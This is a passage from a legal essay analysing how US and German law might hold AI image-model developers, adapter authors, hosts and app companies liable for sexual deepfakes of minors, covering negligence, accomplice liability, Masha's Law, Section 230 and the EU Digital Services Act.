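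If a court does recognise a duty, negligence lets jurors consider more of A's conduct than the design-defect test, which concentrates on the finished model. They can also consider whether A tested for sexual misuse, ignored warnings, skipped a staged release, or should have published the weights at all.

Developers have so far defended themselves on these terms. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI company answered a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. When the parents of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI, the company responded that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release and built in safeguards. Stability's public reply is similar, but in court it would have to say what its "robust safeguards" are and show that they still work after somebody downloads the model.

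### Proving that the carelessness mattered

F must also show that A's particular failure caused her injury. In the invented example, a filter that prevents 30% of misuse would cost $8 million and avoid $12 million of harm, so leaving it out looks careless. But if each victim must prove that the filter would probably have prevented her injury, a 30% chance is too low, and A could be careless towards 2,000 people without having to compensate any of them. If the filter prevented 60% of misuse, every victim would have at least a statistical argument that it would probably have prevented her injury.

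Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was careless because it raised the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. That inference would help F a great deal. Ramakrishnan observes that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so proof that Stability knowingly dropped a working safeguard could help the plaintiffs establish both carelessness and causation.

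F may not even know which model E used, because someone running A's weights at home leaves no record with A. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier kind of release, since victims will find it harder to trace the harm to them. He thinks negligence partly corrects this, because a jury can treat an unjustified open release as careless in itself. Under pure strict liability, A's reasons for choosing the riskier release would be irrelevant, so the difficulty of tracing would remain without that correction.

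In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES recover from its manufacturers according to market share. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later the women often could not identify which one had made the pills their mothers took. Market share would suit image models less well, because they are less interchangeable than pills and a model's popularity for lawful drawing would be a poor measure of its share of fake nudes. The source may also be less uncertain, since investigators can sometimes examine the offender's phone, as apparently happened in the Tennessee case.

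### Public nuisance

Public nuisance claims began with problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. The plaintiffs quote the standard definition, "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public", and argue that companies that enable abuse images endanger everyone. A private person can normally sue only if they suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public. The teenagers probably meet that requirement, because the images show them.

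American courts disagree about whether a lawful product can be a public nuisance. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company did not control the drugs after it sold them. A distributor of open model weights could make almost the same argument. But in 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. They no longer controlled the paint either, but their advertising had helped to create the problem.

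The California approach should protect a developer that merely publishes a general model, but it would be riskier for one that advertises a model as uncensored. Courts usually order the defendant to clean up a nuisance, but A cannot retrieve weights from other people's computers. A could instead pay to help victims get images removed, or leave nudity out of its next model. The teenagers' lawyers say they want better safeguards, which Stability could still provide in future releases.

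### Does giving a model away earn protection?

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that donating code or a model to the public benefits society but does not remove the duty to take care. Developers often describe open models as a gift to the public, and many people assume that the giver can't be liable. Choi compares this assumption to *charitable immunity*, an old rule under which a charity did not have to compensate people it injured through carelessness. American courts began adopting the rule in the 19th century and had largely abandoned it by the late 20th. A patient whom a charity hospital treats carelessly is hurt just as badly as one in a private hospital, and there is no obvious reason to deny her compensation because the hospital does good works.

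The argument is convincing for a company like Stability, which can buy insurance, hire testers and earn money from the attention that a free model brings. Choi also has good grounds for saying that openness alone is no defence. But he is rejecting a special immunity, and a developer without that immunity can still win if F can't prove a duty, a breach or causation.

When courts made hospitals liable, the hospitals could insure themselves, supervise their staff and spread the cost among patients and donors. But B is a volunteer who earns nothing from an adapter, can't see who uses it, and is unlikely to find an insurer willing to cover what strangers do with it. In 1997 Congress protected people who volunteer for non-profit organisations from most claims of ordinary negligence, but that law doesn't help B, who works alone.

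Ramakrishnan raises a similar concern about product liability, which normally covers everyone who supplies a defective product commercially. If courts dropped the commercial requirement to reach a developer that released its model for free, they would also reach a hobbyist who builds that model into a small public app. He thinks it much less plausible that the hobbyist should pay. Negligence law distinguishes the two better, because it does not expect a reasonable hobbyist to do everything a reasonable company does. It would not excuse someone who trains an adapter to undress people in images, since avoiding that takes no special resources.

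Strict liability would also especially discourage developers from releasing free models. Suppose A's free model brings lawful users $100 million in benefits but, even with a good filter, leads to $16 million of harm. Society gains from the release, but if A had to pay the $16 million with no revenue from the model, it would probably not release the weights. Under negligence, A would owe nothing if its precautions were reasonable, and jurors could consider the benefits to others when deciding what was reasonable. However, people harmed despite those precautions would have to seek compensation from E, B or D.

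A also cannot rely on the usual licence disclaimer against F, who never accepted the licence. Open-source licences disclaim practically all liability. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, note that courts have generally allowed software companies to do this, although similar disclaimers rarely work for physical consumer goods.

### Testing in exchange for protection

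Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group that supports open technology, proposed a compromise in those comments. Developers could submit an open model for testing and certification before release, much as car makers and drug companies must meet safety standards. Certification would satisfy the developer's duty of care, and the developer would then face only the lenient rules that apply to ordinary software. Certification would be optional, but a developer that released a model without it would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm.

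With a standard, A would know before release what the law expects, instead of finding out from a jury years later. The group also argues that a standard would give developers a reason to invest in safety and could become stricter as the technology improves. It would also remove some of the current incentive not to test, which exists because a bad test result may help a claimant obtain *punitive damages*, which punish especially bad conduct and are added to compensation.

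It is much less clear what the test would measure, because there is no agreed standard for hostile fine-tuning and there are legal obstacles to testing for CSAM. Regulators would also have to decide whether A's certificate still counts after B alters the model. If it doesn't, B would need a new certificate for every adapter or face strict liability, which would be harsh on the volunteers the scheme is partly meant to encourage.

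Certification might also protect A too well. A drug maker must keep watching for side effects after approval, and can withdraw the drug. A could monitor its released model only through public reports, and could not withdraw it. If researchers found a cheap way to undo A's safeguards a month after release, F would have no claim against A for the years of misuse that followed, unless the safe harbour had an exception for what A should have discovered.

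The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. That would settle whether software is a product, though defect and causation would still be at issue for F. A business that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, which describes D fairly well.

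Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead give developers some immunity if they publish detailed information about their models. The immunity covers mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make when using AI in their work, so it would not protect A from F. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

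## Does knowing about misuse make a distributor an accomplice?

F can win a negligence claim by proving what A should have known. To treat A as an accomplice to E's crime, she or a prosecutor has to prove what A actually knew and, in the United States, usually what A wanted as well. Three states of mind matter here:

- *general knowledge*: A knows that some of the strangers who download its model will make abuse images, but not which ones
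- *knowledge of an offender*: D learns that a particular customer is making them
- *purpose*: B wants people to make them, and shares an adapter for that reason.

Nearly every developer of a capable image model has general knowledge that some users will misuse it. The passage CyberScoop quotes from the complaint against Stability AI alleges little more than this. It claims that, without built-in safeguards, the models "would foreseeably be used to generate CSAM."

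The companies that learn about individual offenders are mostly those that run a service. One of the plaintiffs suing xAI alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images of her from one childhood photograph. Michigan Public reports that, according to the complaint, xAI sent NCMEC a tip in February after an especially violent request. After that tip, xAI would struggle to claim that it knew nothing about him. If he had run Stable Diffusion on his own computer, Stability would never have seen the request.

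### Social media and gun makers

The leading US case arose from the Islamic State's (ISIS) 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an attack. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms. The companies' software had recommended ISIS videos to users, and Google had allegedly shared advertising revenue with the group.

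The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). As Parr (2024) explains in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, the Court used a test with three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of its role in an illegal activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

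The family satisfied the first two elements but not the third. Knowledge and assistance work on a sliding scale, so a defendant that gave only slight help is liable only on strong evidence of a guilty mind. The test comes from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), which involved a woman who had kept the books for her partner's burglary business for years. The court held her liable for a killing during one of his burglaries, although she did not know about it in advance.

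The social media companies had done much less for ISIS. They gave it the same service as everybody else, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used their platforms. The family also failed to say how much advertising money Google had shared. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) quotes the Court's description of aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh*, Justice Thomas compared the platforms to phone companies, which people would not normally accuse of abetting a drug deal arranged by phone.

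The Court gave little weight to the companies' failure to remove ISIS accounts, because the family had not identified a separate legal duty to remove them. A statute that requires safeguards in image generators might create such a duty in F's case. But Parr notes that the family's claim would have failed even with such a duty, because the companies' inaction was too remote from the attack.

Two years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to a physical product. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided illegal sales to drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse, except when the maker knowingly broke gun laws, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers were accomplices. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court unanimously held that Mexico had not done so. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects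 Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Kagan's opinion.

Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to independent wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and Mexico did not name the dealers who broke the law. It also conceded that the manufacturers treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. Mexico objected to the guns themselves as well, including their Spanish model names and the serial numbers that criminals could remove. Kagan answered that law-abiding people also liked the models with Spanish names, and that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice by failing to make serial numbers impossible to remove.

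She contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a doctor to sell morphine illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned that lawbreaking doctors were buying from the company.

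A is much more like the gun makers than the pharmacy. It offers everyone the same file on the same terms, and E may have got it through B, C and D. F's complaint that A did not filter its training data also closely resembles the serial-number argument. That complaint may support a negligence claim, but in accomplice law it describes only a failure to act.

F's case is stronger than Mexico's in two respects. She can identify a crime and probably the criminal, while Mexico accused unnamed dealers of an unspecified number of sales. The plaintiffs suing Stability also allege that it removed a working safeguard to win back users, which would be more than a failure to act. Their lawyer, Annika Martin, told NPR that Stability "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose profit.

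If that is true, Stability acted deliberately, but its purpose may still have been to please people who wanted lawful adult nudity. Kagan's answer about guns that appeal to both cartels and ordinary buyers would apply here. The allegation would be far more damaging if Stability's emails showed that it had relaxed the safeguard to attract people who wanted sexual images of children.

### Can publishing weights violate Masha's Law?

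The suit against Stability includes two federal claims, each with its own elements. One relies on Masha's Law (18 U.S.C. 2255). According to the official text at GovInfo, the law lets a person sue if, as a minor, they were the victim of a crime under any of 14 listed sections and suffered personal injury as a result. They can recover their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, and the court may add punitive damages. Congress abolished the time limit for these claims in 2022.

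Suppose F was 15 in the photograph that E used. Federal law defines child pornography to include a picture altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. F's recognisable face makes her identifiable, even though the body is synthetic. The definition of explicit conduct covers sex acts and "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, so it may not cover every fake nude. If E's picture qualifies, E has probably committed a listed crime and F can sue E.

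Suing A is harder. The original complaint against xAI (Law360, 2026) lists three violations, each of which requires the defendant to have acted knowingly: producing abuse images with intent to distribute them, distributing them, and possessing them. The plaintiffs base all three claims on what happened on xAI's servers. They allege that the servers received lawful photographs, Grok turned them into abuse images, and the servers stored the results before sending them to customers.

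A only published the weights, and E's computer or D's server made the picture. Federal law defines "producing" broadly enough to include publishing and advertising, but A would still have to produce an abuse image, and a general model that has memorised no abuse images isn't itself an abuse image. The allegation that Stability trained on abuse images doesn't help the plaintiff either, because Masha's Law requires each plaintiff to be a victim of the violation she sues over, and the training images showed other children. Those children might have claims of their own.

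F's remaining argument is that A aided E's crime, but Section 2255 doesn't mention people who help. The Anti-Terrorism Act didn't either until Congress added liability for aiding and abetting in 2016. Before then, courts disagreed about whether helpers could be liable, and Parr quotes one appeals court that took the omission to mean they couldn't. The Supreme Court took much the same view of a securities statute in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), and in its recent *Cox* decision it was similarly reluctant to add to what Congress wrote. F could reply that federal criminal law punishes anyone who aids a crime as if they had committed it, so an accomplice also violates the listed section. Even if a judge accepted that, F would still need to show the kind of participation that was missing in *Taamneh*.

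### The trafficking claim

Section 1595 (18 U.S.C. 1595) is more promising for F in one respect, because a company can be liable without knowing about the trafficking. It lets a trafficking victim sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew *or should have known* was engaged in trafficking.

Appeals courts have differed, at least in tone, about what taking part means. In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), one court let a girl's claim proceed against a software company that had supplied customised tools and advice to Backpage, a website notorious for sex advertisements. In *Doe v. Red Roof Inns* (2021), another dismissed claims against hotel franchisors that had collected royalties and allegedly knew of trafficking at the hotels. It held that this did not amount to a joint undertaking with the traffickers. A developer that tunes its model for D's nudification app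 and takes a share of the revenue would look somewhat like Salesforce, while one that lets D download its model for free would look even less involved than the franchisors.

Trafficking a minor for sex means, roughly, recruiting or obtaining a child who will be made to take part in a *commercial sex act*, a sex act for which someone gives or receives something of value. The original complaint alleges that making, holding and sharing the images were commercial sex acts. The offenders traded pictures, which may well count as exchanging something of value, but E used a photograph of F, who took part in no sex act. A court would have to stretch the statute to cover F, even in a claim against E, before it could consider A's liability.

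Each claim has some chance against at least one company in the chain. If D runs the model, its servers make and store the pictures, and Masha's Law may apply to D directly once D knows what the pictures contain. Stability has a much stronger defence to both claims than xAI.

### The German view: accepting the risk

German law may require prosecutors to prove less. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines when the provider of an image model could be an accomplice to a user who makes realistic CSAM. Two computer scientists wrote a baseline case and listed which of its features to vary. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's central cybercrime office and two legal scholars assessed the cases separately, then met to resolve their differences.

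In the baseline case, a developer uses state-of-the-art safeguards while training a general-purpose model, publishes it as a download and has no connection to it afterwards. The developer's terms don't mention CSAM. A user in Germany then makes an abuse image with the model. The user is the main offender, and the developer may have committed the secondary offence of assisting. Only a human being can commit a crime under German law, so a prosecutor would charge the independent developer, the researcher or the person legally responsible for the company.

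These offences require intent, so carelessness is not enough. But German law recognises *conditional intent*, which means seeing that a crime is possible and accepting that it may happen. Someone who sees the same risk but genuinely trusts that nothing will come of it is only negligent, and so not guilty of these offences. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that technical expertise counts against a developer, since an expert who knows how people use image models can't easily claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse this one.

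They think several features of a release would affect the result:

- **Safeguards.** Assistance is unlikely if state-of-the-art measures reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. Weak or missing measures may show that the developer accepted the risk.
- **Terms of use.** A ban on CSAM gives no protection, and a prosecutor could use it to show that the developer foresaw the crime.
- **Nudity.** If the developer advertises nudity as a purpose of the model, this helps to prove intent. If the stated purpose is CSAM, as with some LoRA adapters on the dark web, intent is clear.
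- **Modification.** Liability moves mainly to the last person who altered the model, because the original developer is further from the crime. It does not disappear for the original developer.
- **Drawings.** Making a non-realistic picture is not an offence if the user has no plan to spread it. A developer can't know users' plans, so limiting a model to cartoons doesn't remove the risk.

A ban in the terms of use is good evidence that the distributor foresaw the crime, but it seems to be poor evidence that the distributor accepted it, because people don't usually prohibit what they are content to see happen. A prosecutor would need more, such as proof that the distributor wrote the ban and then skipped an easy safeguard.

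Timing is a greater problem for open models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues judge safeguards at the moment the user gets access, which for open weights is the download. If A released its model in 2024 with the best protection then available, and E downloads it in 2026, A's protection has to meet the 2026 standard. A can update the file on its own page, but not an old copy that E gets from someone else. The researchers warn that permanent research archives create the same problem. Their rule is also hard to reconcile with the general principle that a defendant must have intent at the time of the act. A prosecutor might have to argue that leaving an outdated file online was a new wrongful act.

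A would also have a defence under a 2000 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about bank staff who helped customers move money abroad anonymously. The court held that people who do their ordinary work, and merely think it possible that a customer will use it for a crime, are not normally accomplices. They become accomplices if they recognise a very high risk that the person they are helping will offend. With millions of mostly lawful users, A could argue that the risk from any one of them is small. German law is therefore closer to *Taamneh* than the phrase "accepting the risk" suggests.

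Moving abroad does not necessarily protect a developer from prosecution. German law treats assistance as taking place both where the helper acts and where the main offender acts, so it can apply to a developer in California if a user in Munich commits the offense. For CSAM, Germany can prosecute foreigners for acts committed entirely abroad. Arresting them is harder when they are outside Germany, so a developer with an office in Berlin faces more risk than one that operates only in California.

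All of this is scholarly interpretation, and no court has adopted it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending German case against an AI provider, and they accept that other experts might disagree. Because prosecutors were involved, the analysis is a useful guide to how a German charge might look, though judges may be less receptive. In one discouraging precedent, a Munich court in 1998 gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers of the internet provider had reached abuse images through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but legislation did not settle providers' position until 2007.

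### How the four distributors compare

The table shows how both systems would treat A, B, C and D, assuming E makes a realistic abuse image showing F as a minor. B's adapter is for nudity in general.

| Party | US law on accomplices | German law, on the study's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Very unlikely to be liable unless it encouraged the crime | Possible if it had weak safeguards and accepted the risk; unlikely with current ones |
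| B, modifier | Unlikely if it promoted only adult nudity | More exposed than A, because it altered the model last and advertised nudity |
| C, host | Unlikely if it treats all files alike; more exposed if it promotes files made for abuse | More exposed once it knows what a particular file is for and keeps offering it |
| D, app company | Exposed if it gives a known offender special help; may also be directly liable for images on its servers | Judged again at every request, because it can update or stop the service each time |

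American and German law differ most in how they treat A. An American court would want evidence that A promoted the crime, while a German prosecutor could start from what A knew and which precautions it failed to take. In Germany, a host may also be liable under a recent offence of operating a criminal trading platform. The limits of that offence are unclear, but a site set up for sharing CSAM models would be an obvious target.

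Suppose B trains its adapter specifically to make sexual images of children. This is the easiest case for liability in both countries. B can't point to many lawful users, as gun makers and social media companies could, because the adapter has hardly any use except the crime. That purpose also makes up for B's ignorance of who will download it. The Supreme Court accepts that someone can aid a whole category of crimes if the help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable", and an adapter made only for committing such crimes comes close to that description. In Germany, B would have intended the crime, which goes beyond accepting the risk of it. A prosecutor in either country would still have to connect the adapter to a crime that some user committed or attempted. New British offences avoid that step by targeting the tools themselves.

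### Do these rules reward ignorance?

If knowing about misuse leads to liability, a developer may prefer not to know. xAI's tip to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is now part of the case against it, and a company that had published weights instead would have had nothing to report. A developer that tests its model for sexual misuse may likewise create evidence that prosecutors can use against it.

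The objection is weaker against US law than it first appears, because general knowledge of misuse does little to make a distributor liable there. The social media companies in *Taamneh* knew that ISIS used their services and still won. A could therefore publish a frank report about misuse of its model without becoming an accomplice. US courts also treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a company that believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But the doctrine is little use against A, because A could not find out who E was even if it tried.

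Accomplice law affects developers' incentives in choosing how to release a model more than in choosing whether to test it. A hosted service will eventually learn about particular offenders, while a publisher of weights will not. Accomplice law therefore adds to the advantage that copyright law already gives developers that cut contact with their users.

German law, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read it, deals with this better. On their reading, experts are taken to be aware of the risk even if they don't monitor their users, and missing safeguards may be evidence that they accepted it. A developer that tests its model and fixes the problems it finds has good evidence that it did not accept the risk, while one that never tests can only claim that it trusted people to behave. The researchers advise providers to host their models, because they can then update safeguards and act on what they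 learn.

A court may infer a guilty mind from a distributor's expertise and its failure to take a precaution. That inference comes close to punishing carelessness as if it were intent, which is a serious objection when the penalty is prison and the defendant may be a graduate student who put a model online with a paper.

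## Do platform immunities protect model developers and hosts?

F may have a good claim and still lose because a statute protects the company she is suing. In the United States, Section 230 bars many claims against online services over what other people post, and a separate safe harbour, 17 U.S.C. 512, covers copyright. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about. Legislators wrote all three for services that carry other people's material, so they suit C, which stores strangers' files, much better than A, which published its own model.

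### Section 230, element by element

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for users' posts, partly because it moderated them. Under that ruling, a service that moderated posts faced more legal risk than one that didn't.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*, in *Bogard v. TikTok*, sets out what a defendant has to show:

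1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website.
2. The claim treats it as a publisher or speaker.
3. Somebody else provided the information that the claim is about.

A claim treats a service as a publisher if it faults the service for posting something or failing to take it down, whether or not the service knew about the content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster posted advertisements on AOL that offered offensive T-shirts and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number, and AOL was slow to remove them after he complained. A federal appeals court held AOL immune, reasoning that a service that became liable on notice would delete whatever anyone complained about.

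The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so a service loses its immunity for content it helped to create. To decide whether it helped enough, courts ask if it made a *material contribution* to what makes the content unlawful, a test that comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website made people looking for a flatmate state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them. The court denied it immunity for those questions, which allegedly broke housing law, but not for a blank box in which users could write what they liked. A claimant who defeats the immunity must still prove the rest of her case, and Roommates.com later won because housing law did not cover the choice of a flatmate.

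### When the model makes the picture

D, the app company, easily satisfies the first element but will probably fail on the third. E gave the app a photograph of a clothed person and a short instruction, and the model drew the naked body. The picture is unlawful because of that body, and D built the app to add it.

A can argue that it only supplied a neutral tool. The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect generative AI, because a model responds to its user's request and builds its answer from what other people wrote, much as autocomplete does. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that summarises a libellous web page, but much weaker for a fake nude of F, because the model had no real nude picture of F to pass on.

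Most other evidence about how courts might rule also points against immunity. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a program which writes poetry does more than pick, choose, analyse or digest content, and so falls outside Section 230. The Court then decided the case without interpreting the statute. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said it doesn't cover generative AI, though judges give little weight to what legislators say afterwards. In 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI expressly. Developers could cite the bill as a sign that existing law protects them, but the senators may just have wanted to remove doubt.

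Developers have been slow to test Section 230 immunity in court. Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case over a false answer from ChatGPT, on grounds other than Section 230.

A may lose an immunity defence by publishing weights and having no contact with users, although that lack of contact helps it in copyright and accomplice law. The statute defines an interactive computer service as one that gives multiple users access to a server. The definition includes some suppliers of software, and in *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009) a federal appeals court applied it to a security program that people installed on their own computers, because the program connected to the company's servers for updates. A's model, however, can run on E's computer without an internet connection. A's download page is an online service,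 but F isn't complaining about the page.

F can also avoid the second element by challenging A's own design choices. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a crash sued over the same Snapchat speed feature as in *Maynard*. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because Snap had built the feature, and the duty to design a safe product has nothing to do with publishing. F's complaint that A left nudity in its training data is also about design, since A never decided whether to publish E's picture and probably never saw it.

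### When the host only stores the file

C has a much stronger case for immunity because B supplied the adapter, C displays it on a website, and the claim that C should have deleted it treats C as a publisher. Under *Zeran*, F's complaint to C does not weaken that case.

F could reply that an adapter is a tool, whereas Section 230 protects the posting of information. A recent ruling on apps, which resemble adapters in that they do their harm when somebody runs them, suggests that this argument would fail. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over fake investment apps in the Google Play Store. The plaintiffs had lost money to "pig butchering", in which a swindler befriends a victim and then proposes an investment. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, the judge found that Section 230 barred the claims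 but let the plaintiffs amend them.

The plaintiffs had tried to avoid the immunity by accusing Google of falsely advertising the store as safe. That approach sometimes works. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), a federal appeals court let users sue an anonymous messaging app that allegedly broke its promise to unmask bullies. C's content policy may make similar promises, but F was never C's customer and did not rely on them.

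F would gain little by calling C's moderation a defective product. The plaintiffs in *Bogard* had reported videos of choking challenges and other dangerous material to YouTube and TikTok. The platforms left most of the videos up, and the plaintiffs alleged that the automated reporting tools were defective. The court rejected that claim under product liability law before reaching Section 230. The supposed defect was that the tools made decisions the plaintiffs disagreed with.

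A host can still owe duties unrelated to publishing. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), two boys sued after abusers tricked them into making sexual videos, which then spread on the site. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred their claims over Twitter's failure to remove the videos. But it let them pursue claims that Twitter had failed to report the videos promptly to NCMEC, as federal law requires once a company knows of them, and had made reporting too difficult for users. C should therefore have a working complaints form, and it must report any abuse image it finds among an adapter's samples.

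The plaintiffs in *Amy v. Apple*, filed in December 2024, want to go further. They are survivors of child abuse who claim that Apple's product is defective because the company abandoned a system, announced in 2021, for detecting known abuse images in iCloud storage. Apple can respond that the complaint is really about files its customers stored. Even if the plaintiffs' theory is right, it would give F only limited help, because Apple could have compared each picture with a list of known abuse images, and no comparable list exists of what weights can do. C could, however, keep a digital fingerprint of every adapter it removes and block exact copies.

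Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects hosts that recommend the content they store. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one appeals court treated the app's recommendation of a choking video to a ten-year-old girl as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Another held in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) that recommending content is part of publishing it, and so is protected. If C's home page promotes B's adapter, C's immunity may depend on where F sues.

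### Claims that Section 230 does not block

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so it would not stop the Justice Department from prosecuting C for knowingly distributing abuse images. Most courts apply this exception only to prosecutions, so it does not help a plaintiff suing under Masha's Law, even though that civil claim depends on a federal crime.

The 2018 trafficking exception allows civil claims under Section 1595, which normally reaches a company that *should have known* about the trafficking. But in *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a website loses its immunity only if its own conduct violates the criminal trafficking statute, which generally requires actual knowledge. F therefore loses the main advantage of the trafficking claim, its lower knowledge standard, against a host that has immunity.

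The exception for intellectual property matters more to model hosts. Section 230 does not block copyright claims, but courts disagree about whether it blocks claims under the *right of publicity*, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name and face. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the appeals court for the western states limited the exception to federal law. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania read the exception to include state law, and let a television presenter sue over an advertisement that used her picture. An actress might use *Hepp* against a host that stores an adapter for generating her face. F would find it harder, because she is not famous and her likeness may have no commercial value.

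Congress can also impose new duties directly, as it did in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate imagery when a victim requests it.

### A copyright notice against a model file

Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, so C needs the safe harbour in section 512, which protects a host from damages for infringing material that users store on its site. To qualify, the host must register an agent to receive complaints, have a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers, and act promptly on valid notices. It has no duty to search for infringements, but it must remove specific material if it knows that the material infringes, or knows of facts that make the infringement obvious. It can also lose the protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, although courts have required more control than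 the power to delete a file.

Suppose a film studio complains about B's adapter for a cartoon character. The notice has to identify the film and the file, and state in good faith that the use is unauthorised. C deletes the adapter and tells B. If B thinks the studio is wrong, B can send a counter-notice. C must then restore the file 10 to 14 business days later unless the studio sues. In the counter-notice, B has to give a real name and address, accept a federal court's jurisdiction, and swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. Few anonymous hobbyists will do that, even if they have a good defence.

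The procedure relies on someone being able to see what is wrong with the material by looking at it. This is easy for sample pictures on the adapter's page, which C can delete without removing anything else. For the weights, the studio has to claim that the file contains a copy of the film, which C can't easily check. If the studio objects only that people could *use* the adapter to draw the character, its notice doesn't really fit section 512, because it identifies no infringing material on C's site. These difficulties illustrate why Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied the sites that distribute models, describe moderating them as a difficult policy problem.

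If C rejects a weak notice, it loses only the safe harbour and does not automatically become liable. After *Cox*, receiving the notice would not make C a contributory infringer. C may still delete B's file, because it gains nothing by defending it and could owe damages if a court later held that C had directly infringed. Hosts are therefore likely to remove some lawful adapters after copyright complaints. Section 230, however, lets them keep an adapter for undressing people even after F complains.

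If B's page shows a selfie that F took, F can use section 512 herself, and C would have to remove the selfie to stay protected. She can't use section 512 in the same way against the adapter unless it has memorised her photograph.

### Europe: an exemption that ends with knowledge

Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for what users store if it does not know that the material is illegal and acts promptly once it finds out. For damages claims, it also loses the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor. A host that voluntarily searches for illegal material in good faith does not lose its exemption by doing so.

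F can therefore do much more against C in Europe than in the United States. C must offer a way to report illegal content. F's notice should give the file's exact location and explain why the file is illegal. The notice counts as giving C knowledge if a diligent host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If C then leaves the file up, C loses the exemption, but F still needs a claim under national law.

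It is harder to say whether B's adapter is "illegal content". The DSA defines the term as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. Examples in its preamble include abuse images, intimate pictures shared without consent, and the sale of counterfeit or non-compliant products. The preamble adds that an eyewitness video of a crime isn't illegal just because it shows an illegal act.

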